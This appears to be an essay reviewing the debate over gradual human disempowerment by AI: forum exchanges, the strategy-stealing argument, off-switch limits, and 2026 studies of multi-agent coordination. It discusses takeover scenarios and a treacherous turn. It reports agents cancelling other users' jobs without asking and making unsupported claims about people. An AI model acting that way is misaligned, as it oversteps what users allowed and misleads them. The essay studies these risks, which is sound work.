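Davidson then builds the best opposing case he can. In it, about twenty leading AI companies and several geopolitical blocs compete, and most people prefer flattering AIs to truthful ones. Leaders can't make binding deals because no country will let a rival's AI inspect its own AIs closely enough to trust them. He finds this case more convincing than he expected, though still unlikely.

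The two outcomes would feel much alike to most people, who would lack income and political influence whether or not a few dozen executives kept both. The difference matters more for prevention. Spreading ownership widely would address much of Davidson's worry, but it would achieve less if, as Kulveit argued in reply, ownership could stop giving owners real control.

### Owners in name only

In a comment under Davidson's post, Kulveit questions the hope that everyone could live off index funds, which hold small stakes in many companies, doubting that a fund could track a radically changing economy. Another commenter added that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI at the time. A third replied that AIs would face at least the same barriers. Such rules move wealth from some people to others, which fits Davidson's prediction better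 than Kulveit's.

Kulveit also argues that people would depend more on the state once they no longer earned wages, because the state enforces property rights and taxes. Davidson asked why, since property already depends completely on the state. The commenter who had raised the investment rules gave the good answer that a pensioner may starve if she loses her pension, whereas a worker who loses her savings can earn more money.

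Kulveit's main example is the British monarchy. In about the thirteenth century the king had a large say in customs duties and could spend the money. Officials still collect revenue in the king's name, but he now has almost no say in it. Kulveit expects the AIs in a ministry to serve the ministry and not the minister, who would end up rubber-stamping their work. He thinks that if they served a president personally, the country would be moving toward dictatorship, and both the state and its citizens would resist. Davidson asked why officials wouldn't see this coming and change the AIs' goals.

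The English monarchy shows that formal power can become nominal, but it's weaker evidence that this happens quietly. As another commenter noted, Charles I was beheaded and James II was deposed, so the history looks more like a violent takeover.

In a comment, another of the paper's authors gives a better answer to Davidson's point about leaders. A leader might knowingly accept a deal in which he is rich and powerful for a hundred years and his AI then decides what to do with whatever he leaves. Each leader who takes such a deal gains an advantage now, which puts pressure on the others to match it, even if nobody is deceived and no AI disobeys.

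In the 80,000 Hours interview, Duvenaud uses the example of the English aristocracy, which Barnett had used to show that losing power can be painless. Before the Industrial Revolution, aristocrats owned the land, had the political connections and mostly knew the entrepreneurs, yet they largely missed out on the new wealth. Duvenaud imagines future owners as a small group who legally own a machine economy hundreds or thousands of times larger than today's. They would not produce anything or understand what was going on, and he doubts that others would keep respecting their property.

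He describes one way they could lose it. Life might be comfortable for a long time, until growth made land or energy scarce again. A family on an acre of land would then be using resources that could run perhaps millions of virtual beings, and the public might come to see those beings as more deserving. Property taxes already push some older people out of houses larger than they need. Higher taxes could push people off their land without formal confiscation.

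Duvenaud admits he has no "slam-dunk story" and calls this one of the fuzzier parts of the argument. He finds it plausible that people would keep a small rent forever. So he makes a good case that property rights would be fragile, but not that they would fail. Wiblin's summary of the interview puts Duvenaud's probability of "doom" by 2100 at 70 to 80 per cent, a figure that isn't specific to lost property. Duvenaud thinks the most likely course is some gradual disempowerment followed by a faster takeover.

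### A worked example

In this illustration, AIs start with 1 per cent of all wealth and people with 99 per cent, as in the earlier example about Barnett's argument, but both fortunes grow faster. If AI wealth grows at a yearly rate *a* and human wealth at a lower rate *h*, the two are equal after ln 99 ÷ ln((1 + *a*)/(1 + *h*)) years. With growth of 30 per cent for AIs and 20 per cent for people, that takes about 57 years. With 100 and 50 per cent, it takes about 16 years.

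If both grow at the same rate, the AIs' share stays at 1 per cent, however fast the economy expands. A tax that took half of the AIs' gains would cut their growth to 15 per cent in the first case and 50 per cent in the second. Even before counting what people received from the tax, the AIs' share would then shrink in the first case and stay level in the second.

Davidson would reject the gap in growth rates, because people could have equally capable AIs invest for them. His argument would be close to Paul Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption, which holds that people with aligned AI can keep their share of influence by copying any strategy for gaining it. He would also ask how the AIs came to own the first 1 per cent. They might have acquired it under a law like the one President Javier Milei of Argentina proposed in 2026, which, as Pearson and Cowen describe it, would let AI agents own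 and manage corporations.

Cowen would reject the rates, which are many times higher than the growth he forecasts. He could also object to adding up the wealth of all AIs, since competing agents don't act as a bloc.

Mowshowitz and Kulveit would dispute the 99 per cent figure. If AIs already decide how to invest and spend that money, people control much less than their legal share from the first day. Duvenaud would question whether the law would protect the owners for all 57 years. The tax would also have to last that long.

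## The comment discussion: would AI that obeys its user be enough?

Mowshowitz's review also appeared on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post. The main exchange in the comments concerned his remark that current technical plans are "necessary but not sufficient". He meant that people could succeed completely in making AI obey its users and still lose control. A commenter thought this wasn't quite accurate, because corrigibility would solve exactly this problem.

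Corrigibility usually means that an AI accepts correction, for example by letting people change its goals or switch it off. The commenter meant something more demanding, an AI that works as an extension of its user. Such an AI is like prosthetic legs, with which the user still does the walking, while an independent agent, however loyal, is like someone who carries the user in a sedan chair. The commenter admitted that this kind of corrigibility was still only a concept, but thought it was at least a research direction that addressed disempowerment directly.

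The proposal challenges Mowshowitz's seventh premise, that owners will have to let their AIs act alone, by treating the AI as part of the user, which leaves nobody else to hand the decision to. But the wholesaler whose competitor lets an AI sign contracts overnight is as slow as before if her own AI waits until she wakes up. If it signs without her, it has to work out what she would have wanted, as a good separate agent would. The commenter could reply that her thinking now includes the AI's, but that is much harder to accept when the AI does nearly all the thinking than when it adds a little to what she knows.

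Better legs also don't change the race. If every runner gets them, everyone runs faster and most of them still lose.

### Duvenaud's question

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, agreed with the commenter but pointed out that the paper's authors did not, so Mowshowitz had represented them accurately. He wasn't sure where exactly they disagreed. They might doubt that everyone would get an AI aligned to them, even if such AI were possible at no extra cost. Or they might think that people would lose control even if everyone had one and it managed their assets and power for them. He guessed the second. (Another commenter thought it less than 50 per cent likely that alignment would cost nothing extra.)

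Duvenaud confirmed the guess. He thought the answer depended on whether collective action problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together, which he considered an empirical question.

Duvenaud's first example is an arms race among local governments, each with its own AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to it, or they might race to precommit, binding themselves in advance so that the other side has to give way. Suppose two cities are dividing 100 square miles of land. If one diplomat irrevocably commits to taking at least 60, the other city does best to accept 40. If both commit to 60, no division is possible and the arms race continues. Smarter diplomats can commit faster and more convincingly, but this applies to both sides. Duvenaud also suggests that the less sophisticated diplomats might turn down a complicated power-sharing deal because they fear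 it would eventually disempower them. They could be right to refuse, since they couldn't tell whether a contract they don't understand is a trap.

Intelligence helps with some of this, since smarter diplomats could design better inspections, or commit only on condition that the other side doesn't. So the example shows that faithful diplomats could fail, but it gives no reason to think they usually would.

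The second example resembles the forest beside a growing city that he later described to 80,000 Hours, except that some of the monkeys have human representatives who sincerely argue for them. Other people, companies and governments care about their own growth and security. The representatives see what is happening, but they can't always make as much money as people who have no monkeys to look after, and they become a small, weak constituency. Companies bid enormous sums for the land and the government taxes it heavily, so even monkeys with index funds eventually have to sell, and then they go broke paying rent.

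Duvenaud called this the closest simple analogy he had found and asked people to say where it fails. It fails in one respect because the city is full of people who don't represent any monkey, while Greenblatt asked about a world in which everyone has a faithful AI that also controls their assets. The monkeys' trouble comes largely from these independent competitors, and someone who thinks aligned AIs would all answer to people can ask where AI competitors would come from. Mowshowitz would say that people would set such AIs free on purpose.

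### Copying the winning strategy

Greenblatt makes his case at greater length under the LessWrong post that announced the paper. It rests on Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption and goes like this:

1. People start out with nearly all the wealth and political influence.
2. Each of them has an AI that faithfully represents them. AI work is cheap, so even someone with small holdings is represented well.
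3. If some strategy makes another party's wealth or influence grow faster, these AIs can use it too.
4. People therefore keep roughly the share they started with, and they don't have to agree on anything to do so.

The last step makes this a real challenge to the paper. Duvenaud asks whether AIs could negotiate a way out of a collective action problem, and Greenblatt answers that people might keep control even if the AIs couldn't. He allows that power could be extremely unequal and industry could destroy most of the biosphere while people still controlled the future through their AIs. He also assumes that people are physically safe from weapons that favour the attacker, such as engineered diseases, and is optimistic about achieving this safety within a year or two of wildly superhuman AI.

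Christiano's example shows how much influence people could lose by caring about things other than the future. In it, an unaligned AI has 1 per cent of the world's resources and people have 99 per cent. The AI spends all of its resources on influencing the future, and people spend a tenth of theirs. The AI's share of the influence is then 1 ÷ (1 + 9.9), or about 9 per cent. That is about nine times its starting share, but people take this loss only once, and they could tax some of it back.

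The monkeys' representatives fail at step 3 because looking after monkeys makes them worse at earning money. Whether AIs would have the same handicap depends on what their users ask for. An AI told to save and invest for its user has no obvious reason to earn less than an independent one. An AI that must also keep a human fed, housed and breathing clean air has a cost that its competitors lack, though that cost might be tiny in a much richer economy.

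One of the paper's authors objected to step 2. He argued that companies and states develop and deploy most AI, and that they are much less aligned with people than they look. If AI serves them, it helps them keep power for longer than people do. Greenblatt replied that at least some people would keep power, because shareholders, board members and officials would ask their AIs whether a change in how their organisation is run would disempower them, and then vote against it. They would do this out of selfishness, without coordinating. The author thought Greenblatt was overestimating how much even a prime minister directs his institution today. He also imagined how a helpful, law-abiding AI might answer someone who asked it for advice. It would agree that people were gradually losing power and that the government needed massive reform, but explain that it couldn't legally help to destabilise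 the government, and offer mental health advice instead.

The joke points to a real gap in Greenblatt's argument, since an AI can be honest, harmless and law-abiding and still be unable to help its user resist the institution that supervises it. Another commenter argued that organisations would never wait for the advice, because letting people deliberate for hours or weeks would be "organizational suicide" when an AI can simulate a meeting in seconds. Greenblatt answered that he only needed people to ask for advice at all, and that they could also let an aligned AI make every decision for them. Mowshowitz sees that second option as the loss of control, but Greenblatt doesn't, as long as the AI is still working for the person. Much of the disagreement seems to be about what counts as losing control, which a forecast can't settle.

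Duvenaud replied to Greenblatt that if competitors can coordinate easily, "we might be fine", but if coordination is hard, they might knowingly walk into the trap. He described a government that deploys a slightly superhuman AI for its own use. Some officials want it to care about world peace and others want it to put the country first, so the AI gets muddled instructions. Factions keep competing to edit them, and the AI ends up devoted to the growth of one power structure, with everyone else permanently on the margins. Greenblatt agreed that an AI aligned to a target like that could cause an existential problem. Both therefore think it matters enormously whom the AI serves, which narrows their dispute a good deal.

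Greenblatt hadn't read the paper in detail, and when someone complained that his comment was getting too much approval, he agreed and downvoted it himself. Duvenaud disagreed with the complaint, saying Greenblatt had raised an obvious objection that the paper didn't directly address.

### What if people want the wrong things?

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, replied to Greenblatt with two arguments he was weighing, one optimistic and one pessimistic. The optimistic argument is that people don't want bad things to happen, so if they ask an AI what is coming and it warns them, they will ask what they can do about it. The pessimistic one, which Byrnes calls a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom," is that if people lack wisdom, an AI that serves their preferences won't create any.

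Byrnes's reason is that people's preferences conflict. Someone may want a good life in twenty years but also want, right now, not to cause trouble or question a cherished belief. An AI that respects the second wish can follow the person's preferences as well as anyone could, and the person may still end up miserable or dead. So a bad result doesn't prove that the AI was misaligned, and Byrnes thinks Christiano's optimism relies on assuming that it does.

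Developers could build AI that gives more weight to what people would want on reflection. But then the developers supply the wisdom, and the AI deliberately changes its users' minds. Keeping people in control was supposed to let them correct mistakes, but Byrnes worries that developers would have to get this kind of AI right the first time. This is also a problem for the commenter's comparison of AI to prosthetic legs, because legs that take you where you ought to go do more than carry out your choices.

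One commenter again appealed to the strategy-stealing assumption, arguing that if only 1 per cent of people listen to good advice, those people keep their influence, and humanity's control falls by a factor of 100 but not to zero. Someone replied that this doesn't work for problems that can be solved only if nearly everyone listens. If half the relevant decision-makers let their AIs negotiate a treaty on AI oversight and the other half think it's stupid, the race continues. Similarly, if half of a government's officials early in a pandemic ask their AIs how to make testing legal and the other half ask how to follow the rules and avoid embarrassment, testing may well stay illegal.

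Suppose 20 companies are racing, each has a 95 per cent chance of taking good advice, and they decide independently. On average, 95 per cent of them will act wisely, but the chance that all 20 will agree to a treaty is 0.95^20, or about 36 per cent. This doesn't affect Greenblatt's argument, which is about shares of influence, but it does affect any problem that can only be solved by general agreement.

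### Tests with groups of AI agents

By late 2026, researchers could test a small version of Duvenaud's question on actual AI systems. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one AI agent that served a whole group of users with a team of agents that each served one user. The study used up to five models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, and 77 scenarios in four simulated settings. The users' requests competed for something scarce, but sensible compromises were available.

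In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. A single Opus 5 agent acting for everyone achieved 64 per cent of the best possible result. Teams of Opus 5 agents achieved 30 per cent when they could message one another and 7 per cent when they couldn't. In larger teams, many agents never acted. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs between four and seven times a run without asking. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, so what is good for the group may not feel fair to its members.

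In another setting, agents ordered food or booked lodging together, and one user had a special request. A single agent honoured it about twice as often as a team did. The request nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases that agent paid before reading it.

These failures look more like bad management than an arms race, and several were easy to fix. When the software stopped agents from paying before they had read their messages, 73 per cent of the failed Opus 5 runs succeeded on a second try, against 46 per cent of those rerun without the change. In a simulated clinic, where each patient's agent tried to get an urgent appointment, three extra instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from about 71 to 95 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for a single agent. On this evidence, coordination can be easy, but somebody had to be in a position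 to write the rule and make every agent follow it. Paliskara and colleagues warn that systems that arise on their own won't always have a team lead, and rival states don't have one.

The clinic results also roughly indicate whether more capable models coordinate better. The table shows results from before the extra instructions were added, for the harder version, in which facts about each patient arrived over several calls. The last column is the team's success rate divided by the single agent's.

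| Model | One agent for all patients | One agent per patient | Team as share of single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 92.6% | 56.9% | 61% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.6% | 70.2% | 83% |
| Qwen3.8-max | 76.3% | 67.9% | 89% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 70.2% | 44.9% | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.6% | 44.8% | 75% |

There is no clear trend. The model that did best alone lost the most when each patient had a separate agent. Results from five models in one simulated clinic can't answer Duvenaud's question, but they don't support the idea that coordination simply improves with ability.

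Agents that think alike also have trouble acting differently when they need to. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), each group of nine agents had to divide itself between two services, and could finish eight jobs only if at least six agents chose one service and at least two chose the other. Groups did better when each agent received a different random number than when all nine received the same one, because the different numbers gave identical agents a reason to act differently. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) reports a similar problem in traffic. When everyone received the same warning about a road, the AI agents stayed away from the road they should have used. In one mixed group, the AI agents' trips averaged 80 minutes and people's averaged 44. If most of the world consults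 a few models, each person could get advice that is reasonable on its own but goes wrong when everyone follows it.

Simulations like these can show that separate agents can do badly as a group without plotting against people, and which fixes work in a given setting. They are poor evidence about faithful superhuman representatives. In the food and lodging scenarios, more than half the Claude team runs included an agent making an unsupported claim about a person, so these agents weren't the trustworthy representatives Greenblatt assumes. The runs were also short, and no agent could build up wealth, change the law or replace the people it worked for. The paper's argument is about what happens after agents have been doing these things for years.

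### Keeping the off switch

A person who can't direct an AI in detail might still be able to turn it off. *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs* (GideonF, 2025) lists ways this might not help. This LessWrong post summarises an early draft of a paper written with four of the "Gradual Disempowerment" authors as mentors, so it develops their view more than it tests it independently.

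In some of the paths, the people in charge might use AI to concentrate power in their own hands or might choose to give it to the AIs. Others depend on the AIs, for example when laws lock in their position or when they shape culture until people's values drift. The remaining paths are closest to Duvenaud's question, in which shutting the AI down would do too much damage, anyone who keeps a human veto becomes uncompetitive, or people never get good enough at coordinating. For example, a city that runs its power grid and hospitals on AI may have a working off switch that no mayor would dare to use. The problem remains even with prosthetic legs, because the user is free to stop using them but has every reason not to.

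The post lists many routes to disempowerment that an off switch leaves open, but it doesn't show how likely any of them is. A commenter under the original paper had listed three properties of today's world that make disempowerment less likely and asked which would fail first. One of the authors expected it to be the one about AI rights. That is a reasonable guess, but the commenter still wanted a simple story in which every step is plausible and power ends up with AIs rather than with shareholders, dictators or corrupt politicians. Such a story would have to explain how the shareholders lost their purchasing power and what stops a politician from winning an election by pointing out that everyone is starving.

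### Other comments on the review

Kulveit liked the review but worried that readers would think people can solve alignment first (Phase 1) and deal with everything else afterward (Phase 2). He thinks Phase 2 forces already interfere with Phase 1. For instance, people who feel patriotic about AI want their country to build it as fast as possible, and developers may overestimate how much control they personally have over the process. If he is right, the plan to solve alignment and then ask an aligned AI for help could fail at the alignment stage.

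Another commenter thought everything depended on Phase 1, because "aligned" means little without specifying with what and with whom. They argued that an ASI aligned with humanity as a whole would make Phase 2 much less frightening. That's probably true, but it's unclear who would build such an AI when companies and governments are paying for AI that serves them. A third commenter described an AI that would protect people from existential risks and refuse work that would replace them, but doubted that any company would want it.

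Commenters also disagreed over the word "existential". One called gradual disempowerment a problem but not an existential threat in itself. They argued that if a random billionaire took over the Earth, killed almost everyone else and lived a very rich life with obedient AIs, humanity's potential would technically be fulfilled. Another commenter found this "quite disgusting" and said such a future would terribly impoverish human diversity and values. The first replied that human potential, strictly speaking, doesn't depend on which values the surviving humans hold. The definition in GideonF's post might also exclude the billionaire's world, since it requires humanity to lose all meaningful influence and he is still human. That seems a good reason not to judge how worrying a future is by whether it fits the definition.

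One reader asked how to divide effort between gradual disempowerment and a treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to seize power. The reader also offered an argument against working on gradual disempowerment now. If millions of people will see the problem and still fail to make society act, a tiny community that sees it early should find that even harder, just as a few people in 1990 who foresaw the fake news of 2020 probably couldn't have stopped it.

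Duvenaud answered that work on treacherous turns was still underfunded, and that gradual disempowerment was "much less shovel-ready as a discipline". He thought the division might not matter much, partly because the two kinds of work may need different skills. Acknowledging Greenblatt, he also granted that AIs aligned to a person or organisation would at some point start working on the problem for them. He didn't address the 1990 comparison. One answer is that a rule is easier to pass before an industry is rich enough to fight it, as the paper's feedback loop would predict.

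On Substack, where Mowshowitz publishes as thezvi, an admiring reader was puzzled that he had built so much of the review around Tyler Cowen. The reader thought Cowen wasn't influential enough to matter here and had gotten the argument wrong, perhaps on purpose. The reader would rather have aimed the review at Elon Musk. There is no evidence for the suspicion about Cowen's motives. Cowen's question about ownership deserved a long answer anyway, since Greenblatt and Davidson, who know the field well, arrived at versions of it themselves. Another Substack reader, who was young and found the argument convincing, asked what an ordinary person is supposed to do about it.
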